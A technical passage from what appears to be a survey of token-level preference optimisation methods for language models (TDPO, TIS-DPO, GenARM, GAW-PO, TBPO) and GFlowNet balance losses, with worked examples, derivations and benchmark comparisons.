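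The original experiments trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues. The second version's answers had a predictive entropy of 4.9, against 3.2 for DPO, and its alignment accuracy was 67%, against 59%. Later comparisons are less favourable to TDPO. *TGDPO* (2025) reports that it performs very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

TGDPO guides DPO with token rewards from an existing model, and its results depend heavily on the source of those rewards. On one model, rewards from a DPO run gave 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while rewards from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, gave 26.9. TDPO scored 11.0.

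### The gap between two contrasted models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, use two auxiliary models, one that favours good tokens ($\pi^+$) and one that favours bad tokens ($\pi^-$). A token's weight depends on how strongly the two disagree about it:

$$w_t = \exp\left(\pm\,\mathrm{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(a_t \mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right).$$

The sign is plus for chosen answers and minus for rejected ones, and the clamp keeps values within the two limits. The weights multiply the log-ratio rewards in the DPO loss, as they do in Se-DPO. The loss also includes a weighted form of TDPO's KL term. The name stands for token-level importance sampling. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, which would justify DPO's equal treatment of tokens. The weights correct for the difference between that dataset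 and the real one.

They tried three ways of making the two models. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model two opposite prompts, as LLMdoctor also does. The second fine-tunes one copy on chosen answers and another on rejected ones. The third runs DPO twice, the second time with the labels swapped.

The four-answer example illustrates the third way at $\beta = 1$. A model trained on swapped labels would start with *a* only 27% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary target. When *ac* is the chosen answer, *a* gets a weight of 2.75 and *c* gets 2. When *bd* is the rejected answer, *b* would get 2.91, but the clamp reduces this to 1.65, and *d* gets 1. The clamp allows weights of up to 4.48 for chosen tokens but only 1.65 for rejected ones.

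On the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset, with Llama 2 7B, an automatic classifier judged 96.7% of the doubled DPO run's answers safe, compared with 89.6% for separate fine-tuning and 74.4% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, contrasted prompts scored 80.1% on the original data, slightly below DPO's 81.2%. On answers that the model had itself written under such prompts, they beat DPO by 68.3% to 49.8%.

Setting every weight to 1 brought the Llama result back to 74.9%, so the weights matter, but that may not be because they pick out the right tokens. The lopsided limits also let the chosen answer count for more than the rejected one, and a constant weight of 1 removes that advantage too. Random weights did far worse, at 21%. According to the paper, those weights lay between the two clamping limits. If that is exact, a quarter of them were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction.

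In practice, TIS-DPO's weighted sum probably sharpens the distribution most at the tokens that decide between answers. Preference pairs fix only total rewards, and gradient descent reaches a given total mainly by moving the heavily weighted tokens, because their gradients are larger. If each token's reward were known, heavily weighted tokens would instead have to move less to express a given reward, because the weight multiplies the KL strength at each token in Liu and colleagues' derivation. Se-DPO divides by the weight, so a heavily weighted token has to move more for the same reward.

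### A reward model built from token probabilities

GenARM, a method from 2024, leaves the main model untouched. It trains a second language model $\pi_r$ as a reward model, and defines the reward of an answer as the sum of its log-probabilities, $\sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)$. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one on whole answers. Because the total is a sum over tokens, the reward model can score each candidate for the next token, and generation samples from

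$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\;\pi_r(a \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

A developer can set $\beta$ at generation time to make the answers more or less varied without retraining. The drawback is that a second model has to run for every token.

The formula only approximates the target distribution, because it adjusts each token's probability without accounting for the tokens that may follow. In the running example, the exact reward model gives the token *a* a probability of 0.75. At $\beta = 1$, sampling by this formula reproduces the target because the reference policy is uniform. At $\beta = 0.5$, it produces *a* first 90% of the time, compared with 90.9% under the target. The gap is small here, but it can build up over a long answer. GenARM also has the weakness that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards, since $\pi_r$ scores a text by the probabilities of its exact words.

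### Why chosen answers become less likely

DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, including the one raters preferred. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-ratio falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 15, the loss is the same as if the chosen answer's had risen by 5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 5.

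The gradients explain how it comes about. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. To first order, the log-probability of the chosen answer then changes in proportion to

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. Answers that share much of their content tend to meet the first condition. The second is common when the chosen answer already has a high probability under the model. The error signal for a token with probability $p$ has size $2(1-p)$ at the network's output, so it is 0.2 for a token at 90% and 1.8 for a token at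 10%. Fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen answers makes them more likely and so shortens their gradients. Rafailov and colleagues had already connected this step with the later decline in the chosen answers' likelihood.

The effect depends on shared parameters. If a model stored separate probabilities for every prefix, a small step on one pair could never lower the probability of that pair's chosen answer. In the running example, a step on the pair ac and bd makes a more likely at the start and c more likely after a. A real network uses the same parameters in all contexts, so penalising a correct calculation in a rejected solution also makes it less likely in a chosen one.

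When both answers in a pair become less likely, probability shifts to other texts that no rater has compared with anything, which is a concern for diversity. Liu and colleagues observed this decline in both answers for DPO on Reddit summaries and found that the chosen answer's reward rose under TIS-DPO. However, their TIS-DPO curve shows the weighted reward, so a few heavily weighted tokens could account for the rise even if the answer as a whole became less likely.

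### Comparing the gradients directly

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, turn this account into a weighting rule. For each token of a rejected answer they compute the gradient $g_t^-$ of its log-probability, and take its dot product with the gradient of the chosen answer in the same pair. A large positive value means that penalising the token would also damage the chosen answer. They compute a second dot product with the average gradient of all chosen answers in the dataset and keep the larger of the two as the score $s_t$. The weight is

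$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right).$$

Tokens of the chosen answer keep a weight of 1. To keep the computation manageable, Dutulescu and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters, and they don't store the gradients because they need only the dot products. Finding the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

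The weights look sensible in examples. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. AAO, an earlier method that matches tokens by their context-free embeddings, can't make that distinction.

Besides redistributing the penalty on each rejected answer, GAW-PO roughly halves it, an effect the paper's description obscures. The fraction in the formula always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.489, whereas DPO is equivalent to a weight of 1 on every rejected token. This reduction alone discourages the double decline. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the DPO loss doesn't change, but with a weight of about one half on the rejected side, the margin shrinks and the loss rises.

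In the main comparison, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, 0.97 points above DPO's 41.02. TIS-DPO reached 41.34. All methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint. GAW-PO gained 4.4 points on hard reasoning tasks and 3.4 on a coding benchmark, but lost 3.5 on graduate-level science questions. GAW-PO used five times DPO's learning rate, which confounds the comparison. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the same rate, the methods behaved similarly at larger values of $\beta$, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison.

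The clear advantage appears when $\beta$ is very small. At 0.002 standard DPO loses almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reaches its best average. An ablation at this setting separates the choice of tokens from the weaker penalty:

| Weights on rejected tokens, $\beta = 0.002$ | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| From gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.82 |
| Constant, 0.489 | 45.73 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 |

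Since a constant weight is enough to prevent the collapse, most of the recovery comes from the weaker penalty. Choosing tokens adds another 2.1 points on average, but more than half of that comes from a 13-point gap on the coding benchmark HumanEval+. The gain on the other ten benchmarks averages 1.0 point. There is no constant-weight control at $\beta = 0.1$, so it is unknown how much token selection contributed to the 0.97 points.

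None of these benchmarks measures variety. A $\beta$ of 0.002 is one-fiftieth of the usual 0.1, which in plain DPO would make the target extremely narrow. GAW-PO's weighted loss does not have exactly that target, but high accuracy at this setting is no evidence that the model still gives varied answers.

### A preference model for each position

TDPO, TIS-DPO and GAW-PO keep one comparison per pair and change what goes into it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, make a comparison at every position instead. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), gives every token a score $S$ that depends on the text before it, and applies the Bradley–Terry model at each position. The $t$-th token of the chosen answer, with score $S_t^w$, beats the $t$-th token of the rejected answer, with score $S_t^l$, with probability

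$$\sigma\big(S_t^w - S_t^l\big).$$

Once the answers diverge, tokens at the same position follow different prefixes. The twelfth token of a recipe for teriyaki patties is compared with the twelfth token of a recipe with mayonnaise, and one may be preferred only because the text before it was better.

The two variants of TBPO define $S$ differently. TBPO-Q uses $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$, the expected reward if the model writes token $a$ and the reference policy then finishes the answer. Expressed through the optimal policy, the difference in scores becomes

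$$\hat r_t^w - \hat r_t^l + \beta \log \frac{Z(s_t^w)}{Z(s_t^l)}, \qquad Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}\big].$$

The last term corrects for the quality of the prefixes. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio rewards of c after a and d after b differ by only 0.288, but $Z$ is 3 after a and 1 after b, which adds 1.099. The sum is 1.386, or ln 4, which gives the 80% preference that raters show for ac over bd. Without the correction, c's log-ratio reward alone would have to account for the whole difference, but it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693.

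TBPO-A uses the advantage, which is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ minus its average under the reference policy. The advantage measures how much better a token is than the reference policy's typical choice at the same position. Using it removes $Z$ and leaves a difference between two KL divergences, one for each prefix.

Neither correction can be computed exactly, so TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to predict $\log Z$ from the main model's internal state, and TBPO-A estimates the divergences from the probabilities of single tokens. A long prefix usually occurs only once in a dataset, so a flexible enough extra network could learn to recognise chosen prefixes and fit the labels without any change in the policy. Nguyen and colleagues give the network a single hidden layer and stop its gradients from reaching the main model, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

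The loss averages over positions up to the end of the shorter answer. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the last 100 tokens of the chosen answer, including its end-of-sequence token, receive no training signal. If a solution's only mistake is in its final lines, the loss may leave out the informative part entirely.

At each position, TBPO's loss can take several forms, all derived from Bregman divergences, a family of mismatch measures. One form is the logistic loss of DPO, but with the reported settings the experiments used a different one. Its update for a comparison with margin $m$ is proportional to $(1+e^{-m})/4$, compared with $\sigma(-m)$ in DPO. Both factors are one half at a margin of zero. At a margin of 3, DPO's factor is 0.05 and TBPO's is 0.26. TBPO's factor never falls below a quarter, so training keeps separating tokens that the policy already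 ranks correctly.

### What the optimality theorem recovers

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises their objective recovers the optimal policy. The word "optimal" refers to an objective they take from Zeng and colleagues, whose solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This policy chooses the next token optimally if the reference policy generates everything after it, so it is a one-step improvement over the reference policy. The sequence-level optimum, which DPO aims for, is optimal when the improved policy also generates the rest.

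In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the reference policy completes a with c or d equally often, for an average reward of $(1.386 + 0.693)/2 = 1.040$. The reward after b is 0. The one-step policy therefore generates a first with probability $e^{1.040}/(e^{1.040}+1) = 0.739$, compared with 0.750 for the sequence-level optimum. The two policies agree on the second token because no choice follows it.

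The difference here is only 0.011, but it can be much larger. Suppose that ac has a reward of 1 and ad a reward of −1, that both answers starting with b have a reward of 0.2, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The average reward after a is 0, so the one-step policy starts with b 88% of the time. A policy that has learned to avoid d would get a much higher reward by starting with a, and the sequence-level optimum does so 99.9% of the time. The one-step policy gives too little probability to openings that the reference policy usually continues badly. These could include a hard but sometimes necessary method of solving a problem, which a diverse model should keep.

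The theorem also assumes labels that follow the token-level model, but real labels apply to whole answers. The loss that TBPO minimises treats the preferred answer's token as the winner at every position. If the dataset contains all pairs in the running example equally often, answers that start with a win 73.3% of comparisons with those that start with b. TBPO would then learn a probability of 0.733 for a, slightly below even the one-step value.

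The mismatch is worse for TBPO-A. It predicts that c after a beats d after b 58.6% of the time, because it counts only what these tokens contribute themselves. The rate in the labels is 80%, which TBPO-Q predicts correctly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the two variants' similar benchmark results to both estimating the same correction. But the corrections in the example are 1.10 and 0.06, so the similarity needs another explanation.

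### Benchmark results and the diversity test

The experiments trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 63.82 | – |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1.00 |
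| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 1.33 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 3.04 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 1.41 |
| TBPO without the prefix correction | – | 68.37 | – |

On Llama, moving from DPO to position-by-position comparison adds about 2.1 points, and the prefix correction adds about 2 more. The form of the loss probably doesn't explain the first gain, because BPO, which applies the same family of losses to whole answers, scored 65.72, below DPO. TIS-DPO's large advantage on safety shrinks to about half a point on these general benchmarks, as it did in the GAW-PO comparison.

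Swapping the labels in a random 10% of the pairs lowered TBPO's averages to about 67.5, slightly below TDPO trained on clean data. The other methods weren't tested with swapped labels, so this doesn't show whether TBPO is more or less sensitive to label noise than they are. That sensitivity matters because real labels can be considerably noisier than this.

In tests of open-ended quality, automatic judges compared each method's answers to 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogues with the answers that human raters had chosen. According to one judge, TBPO-A won 96% of the time and DPO won 87.5%. Supervised fine-tuning alone won 86.5%, which suggests that the human-chosen answers were easy to beat. TBPO's answers were also shorter than the other methods', so length does not explain its wins.

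To measure diversity, Nguyen and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 100 UltraFeedback prompts. TIS-DPO lost the most diversity, with the lowest predictive entropy and the most overlap between answers to the same prompt, although its share of distinct words did not fully reflect this. DPO, TDPO and BPO also lost diversity, but less. TBPO had higher entropy and more distinct words than the DPO-style methods, and its answers to the same prompt overlapped little.

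The TIS-DPO result is consistent with how its weights concentrate updates on decisive tokens, though the test did not isolate the cause. The TDPO result casts doubt on the large entropy gain over DPO that Zeng and colleagues measured on an older, smaller model.

TBPO's advantage is promising, but Nguyen and colleagues present it in a scatter plot without a table of values, so its size is hard to judge. Shorter answers also automatically have a higher share of distinct words, because common words have fewer chances to repeat. Answer length explains the entropy result less easily, but none of the three measures shows whether the varied answers were all good.

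### Which signal suits which situation

| Situation | Signal | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DPO model exists and reinforcement learning will follow | Log-ratio rewards | Almost none | They may follow wording rather than meaning |
| The policy drifts too far on rejected answers | TDPO's KL terms | About a third more training time | Assigns no credit to tokens; often close to DPO |
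| A few words decide the label, as in safety, and variety matters little | TIS-DPO with two DPO-trained models | Three times DPO's training time | Narrowest answers in the diversity test |
| The main model must stay unchanged, or $\beta$ must be adjustable during generation | GenARM's reward model | A second model runs for every token | Adjusts each token without looking ahead |
| Rejected answers are mostly correct, as in code, and many runs will use the same data | GAW-PO's gradient weights | About one and a half training runs, once per dataset | A constant weight gives most of the stability; variety unmeasured |
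| Training uses fixed pairs, and both quality and variety matter | TBPO's comparison at each position | 40 to 55% more training time | One-step target; ignores the end of the longer answer |

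## Sampling in proportion to reward: the GFlowNet balance conditions

Generative flow networks come from drug discovery, where chemists want many different promising molecules to test and not just the one that a model scores highest. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to finish each object $y$ with probability proportional to a positive number $R(y)$. The literature calls $R$ the reward, but it is not the Bradley–Terry reward $r$, which can be negative. Here $R$ is the terminal reward. In preference training the natural choice is

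$$R(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the numerator of the closed-form solution for KL-regularised training. In the four-answer example at $\beta = 1$, it is 1 for ac, 0.5 for ad, and 0.25 each for bc and bd.

### Flow through partial texts

*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares a GFlowNet to water running through pipes. The water enters at the empty text, divides at every token, and leaves at the finished answers, with $R(y)$ units leaving at answer $y$. The flow $F(s)$ is the amount of water that passes through the partial text $s$. If generation can end only at complete answers, $F(s)$ is the sum of $R(y)$ over all answers $y$ that begin with $s$.

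In the example, the flow is 2 at the start, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 at a, and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 at b. A policy that chooses each token in proportion to the flow it leads to writes a with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75, and c after a with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3. When we multiply these probabilities along an answer $y$, the intermediate flows cancel and leave $R(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the flow at the start.

These flows contain the same averages that gave the token rewards of an exact DPO model. The average of $e^r$ over the answers that begin with the token a was 3, and the reference policy chooses a with probability 0.5, so the flow through a is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because a flow includes what may follow a token, we can use it to assign credit to an early choice.

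A chemist can often add the same fragments in a different order and get the same molecule, so a partial molecule can have several parents. A GFlowNet that builds molecules therefore needs a backward policy, which specifies the share of the flow into a state that came from each parent. In text, the only possible parent of a prefix is that prefix without its last token, so the backward probability is always 1 and drops out of the formulas.

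This simplification applies to strings, not to their meanings. If one idea has a hundred wordings and another has only one, and all 101 texts have the same terminal reward, the first idea gets a hundred times the probability of the second, so sampling in proportion to reward doesn't by itself guarantee a balanced range of ideas.

### Detailed, trajectory and subtrajectory balance

For a real vocabulary nobody can add up the flows exactly. A GFlowNet estimates them instead, and trains the policy and the estimates until they are consistent. Detailed balance checks one token at a time. For text the condition is

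$$F(s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = F(s_{t+1}),$$

with $R(y)$ in place of the flow once the answer is complete. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}} = \left(\log \frac{F(s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{F(s_{t+1})}\right)^2.$$

If the flows are right but the policy generates a with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, it sends 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 units towards a instead of 1.5. The error is ln(1.8/1.5) = ln 1.2 = 0.182, and the loss is its square, about 0.033. The policy also sends 0.2 units towards b instead of 0.5, for an error of ln 0.4 = −0.916 and a loss of 0.84. The loss is about 25 times as large on b, but the policy now visits b only one time in ten.

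With detailed balance, a reward at the end of an answer can be slow to affect the earlier tokens. Suppose training starts from the reference policy, with estimated flows of 1 at the start and 0.5 at a and b. There is no error at the first token, because 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. There is an error at the second token, because the model sends 0.25 units from a to ac, which should receive 1. An update on this token makes c more likely and raises the estimated flow at a. Only then can an update on the first token raise the probability of a. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the correction has to pass through several hundred estimates, although parameters shared between positions can speed this up.

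Whitammer and colleagues proposed trajectory balance to avoid the delay. For text, it compares the whole answer with its terminal reward in a single step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \left(\log \frac{Z\,\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{R(y)}\right)^2.$$

The only quantity to learn besides the policy is $Z$, one number per prompt. From the same starting point, with $Z = 1$, the error on ac is ln 0.25, and one update raises the probabilities of both a and c.

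Trajectory balance makes individual updates noisier. For the earlier policy, which writes a too often but chooses correctly between c and d, the trajectory balance error is ln 1.2 on both ac and ad. An update on ac therefore lowers the probability of c as well as a, and an update on ad lowers the probability of d as well as a. The unwanted changes to c and d cancel across many samples from the policy, but each update contains them. Detailed balance would leave c and d unchanged if its flows were correct, but incorrect flows bias its updates.

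Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, describe these as two ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. Their subtrajectory balance applies to any segment of an answer, from position $i$ to position $j$:

$$F(s_i) \prod_{t=i}^{j-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = F(s_j).$$

An answer of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ segments, so 200 tokens give 20,100 comparisons. These add little computation because one pass through the network supplies all the probabilities and flows. The loss is a weighted average of the squared log errors, in which a segment of length $k$ gets weight $\lambda^k$. It approaches detailed balance, which uses only single-token segments, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and trajectory balance, which uses only the whole answer, as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

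| Loss | What it compares | What it learns besides the policy | How far one update carries the terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | The flow before and after one token | A flow for every prefix | To the last token, and from there back through the flow estimates |
| Trajectory balance | The probability of the whole answer, times $Z$, and its terminal reward | $Z$ | To every token, with the most noise |
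| Subtrajectory balance | The flows at the two ends of any segment | A flow for every prefix | To every token, through segments of all lengths |

In experiments on grids, molecules and biological sequences, Madan and colleagues found that subtrajectory balance reached the target in fewer steps than the other losses and was less sensitive to its settings. It also worked with longer sequences and sparser rewards. LLMdoctor later combined this loss with token rewards.

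### Getting the flow from the probability of stopping

A language model can usually end its answer at any point, by writing the end-of-sequence token. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, use this to avoid learning flows at all. Of the water that reaches a prefix $s$, a share $\pi(\text{stop} \mid s)$ leaves there, and the amount that leaves should be $R(s)$, the terminal reward of $s$ as a finished text. Hence

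$$F(s) = \frac{R(s)}{\pi(\text{stop} \mid s)}.$$

Let the text a also be a permissible answer, with a terminal reward of 0.5. The flow at a rises from 1.5 to 2, and the correct policy stops there a quarter of the time. Dividing 0.5 by 0.25 gives back the flow of 2. The detailed balance condition becomes

$$R(s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(\text{stop} \mid s_{t+1}) = R(s_{t+1})\,\pi(\text{stop} \mid s_t),$$

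which contains only terminal rewards and the model's own probabilities. Hu and colleagues train on the version for segments, giving all lengths equal weight.

The formula is exact only when the policy has converged. During training it is an estimate, with the advantage of using reward information from every prefix. It also requires a meaningful reward for every prefix. Hu and colleagues have one because their terminal reward is the likelihood of a text under a language model. A reward model fitted to complete answers was trained on few sentences that break off in the middle, so its score for one may mean little. The stopping probability at such a point is also close to zero, so the estimated flow is a ratio of two very small numbers.

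### The same optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning

GFlowNets have a reputation for preserving diversity. *GFlowRL* (2026) gives the usual reason, that reward-maximising reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few high-reward answers. Maximising reward without a penalty does have this effect, but preference training normally includes a penalty.

Consider reinforcement learning that maximises the average of $\log R$ plus the entropy of the policy. Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so with the terminal reward chosen above the objective is

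$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the standard RLHF objective, apart from the constant factor $1/\beta$. Its optimum is $R(y)/Z$, the distribution a GFlowNet samples from when every balance condition holds.

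*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version. For any fixed backward policy, the GFlowNet's policy is the optimal policy of an entropy-regularised problem, and the logarithm of the flow is its value function. When states can have several parents, this equivalence requires adding the logarithm of the backward probability to the reward at every step. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) had stated that GFlowNets and entropy-regularised RL give different results in general, which is true without that extra reward. For text, the extra reward is zero, and researchers had known of the equivalence in this case since 2021. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) credits papers by Mohammadpour and colleagues and by Deleu and colleagues with similar connections.

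The identity behind the closed-form solution gives the amount by which a policy falls short of this optimum. In the example, the policy that writes *a* 90% of the time reaches 0.621, against a maximum of ln 2 = 0.693. The gap of 0.072 is the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.75, 0.25).

Ideal DPO has the same optimum, and for text the link with trajectory balance is direct. Take the trajectory balance errors, before squaring, on the chosen and the rejected answer to one prompt, and subtract one from the other. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

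$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\big[u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

If both errors are zero, DPO's score gap equals the true reward gap. In practice, trajectory balance needs numerical rewards, while DPO needs only the preference label. A GFlowNet trained on preference pairs therefore needs a separate source of numerical rewards, and the token rewards from the earlier sections could provide them.

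If the answers are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss is twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training on such samples is therefore ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with $\log Z$ as the baseline subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. It also shares the weakness of this divergence, which penalizes a policy only lightly for omitting answers. In the example, a policy that never writes b has a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ of only 0.288, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ is infinite.

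*SkillFlow* (2026) proves the equivalence again for AI agents and attributes its method's diversity to the entropy term. This explanation is sound, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty contains the same term. If GFlowNets produce more varied text than a well-run KL-regularised method, the difference must come from the choice of reward, the optimisation, or the use of data sampled from another policy.

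### The case for a different reward

Hu and colleagues showed the effect of changing the target by prompting GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform. PPO with an equal reward for every valid number taught it to produce valid numbers but left the distribution badly skewed, because the policy gradient does not favor any valid number over another when their rewards are equal. GFlowNet training with the same terminal reward for each number reduced the KL divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

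The terminal reward in this experiment has no factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the target excludes the original model's skew. KL-regularised reinforcement learning could aim at the same distribution if its reward included $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every valid number. The GFlowNet's advantage therefore comes from its target, but it is still real, because a GFlowNet requires its user to decide how often each answer should appear. Someone trying to maximise a score may never think to add the extra term.

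Removing the reference factor can change the target distribution substantially. Suppose the reference policy in the four-answer example began with b 90% of the time and still chose the second token at random. Then a would be the first token in 25% of the target's answers with the factor and 75% without it, because the rewards alone favour a.

For open-ended text, removing the reference factor can put most of the probability on nonsense. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If each nonsense string has $e^{r} = 1$, a single good answer would need a reward of about 108 to be as likely as all of them together. The random-number task avoids this problem because only about a hundred answers are valid. In Hu and colleagues' other tasks, a language model's likelihood plays the role of the reference factor.

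One of those tasks was to continue a passage with a likely next sentence. The target was the model's own probability of the sentence raised to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ of 0.875. Lowering the temperature for each token separately has a different effect, because it favors likely words without accounting for what can follow them. With eight samples per prompt, the GFlowNet found more probable sentences than diverse beam search, the best of the usual decoding methods. With five times as much computation, diverse beam search found sentences that were about as probable as the GFlowNet's but much less varied. The experiment shows that a target for whole sentences is useful, but not that reaching it requires a GFlowNet loss, because none of the baselines was a reinforcement-learning method with the same target.

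### The case for easier optimisation

Two methods with the same optimum can differ in how close they get to it. One clear advantage of trajectory balance over the simplest policy gradient is that its updates vanish at the optimum. At the optimum in the example, the reward minus the KL penalty is 0.693 for every answer. A policy gradient without a baseline multiplies each sampled answer's gradient by 0.693, so the updates cancel only on average. Trajectory balance subtracts $\log Z$, also 0.693, so every update is zero. However, reinforcement learning can also use a baseline, and *GFlowRL* reports that the learned $\log Z$ mostly adds noise in large language-model runs.

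GFlowNet losses don't consistently outperform reinforcement learning in direct comparisons. Early experiments found reinforcement learning much worse at matching a target distribution, but Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those experiments used the wrong entropy weight and omitted the step rewards. With both corrected, a soft Q-learning method called Munchausen DQN learned the distribution on a grid faster than all three balance losses when the backward policy was fixed. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the balance losses on a molecule task, while results on sequences of bits were mixed. Subtrajectory balance did better than Munchausen DQN in some of the grid tests where the GFlowNet could also learn a backward policy, which isn't an option for text. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) concludes that any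 entropy-regularised algorithm can train a GFlowNet whose backward policy is fixed.

The strongest argument from optimisation concerns losses that punish omissions more heavily. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, replace the square with other functions of the same error. Each function corresponds to a different divergence when the samples come from the current policy, and all of them have the same minimum. For an error $\Delta = \log(\pi/\pi^*)$, the usual loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$ in their scaling, and the loss for the KL divergence in the opposite direction is

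$$\Delta + e^{-\Delta} - 1.$$

If the policy in the example writes b 0.1% of the time instead of 25%, the usual loss on b is 15 and the alternative loss is 243. On a grid with four separate regions of high reward, a policy trained with the alternative found all four and fitted the distribution sooner than one trained with trajectory balance. A policy trained with a loss that penalizes too much probability more than too little stayed in the first region it found.

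Fawkes and Hartford then trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using answers that were 50 updates old. The losses that punish omissions again produced policies with higher entropy but somewhat lower reward. These results support choosing the loss with care, but they weaken the general claim about GFlowNets, since standard trajectory balance is the mode-seeking baseline that the new losses improve on. Here too, GFlowNet training is close to reinforcement learning, and Fawkes and Hartford note that the team behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models already uses a version of the squared loss.

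### The case for data from another policy

The best argument for the balance losses is that they can learn from answers the current policy would rarely produce. A policy gradient is an average over the policy's own samples. To use another policy's answers without bias, it has to multiply each answer's term by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the current policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the other policy did, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. A few answers with huge weights then dominate the update. A balance loss needs no such weights, because its error should be zero on every answer, whichever policy produced it.

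This matters most after a policy has narrowed. If the policy in the example writes a 99.9% of the time, the detailed balance loss on b is about 30, but the policy would produce b only once in a thousand attempts. Training on an old answer that starts with b applies that loss immediately. Preference datasets contain many answers that a narrowed policy would rarely write, and so do replay buffers, which store answers from earlier in training.

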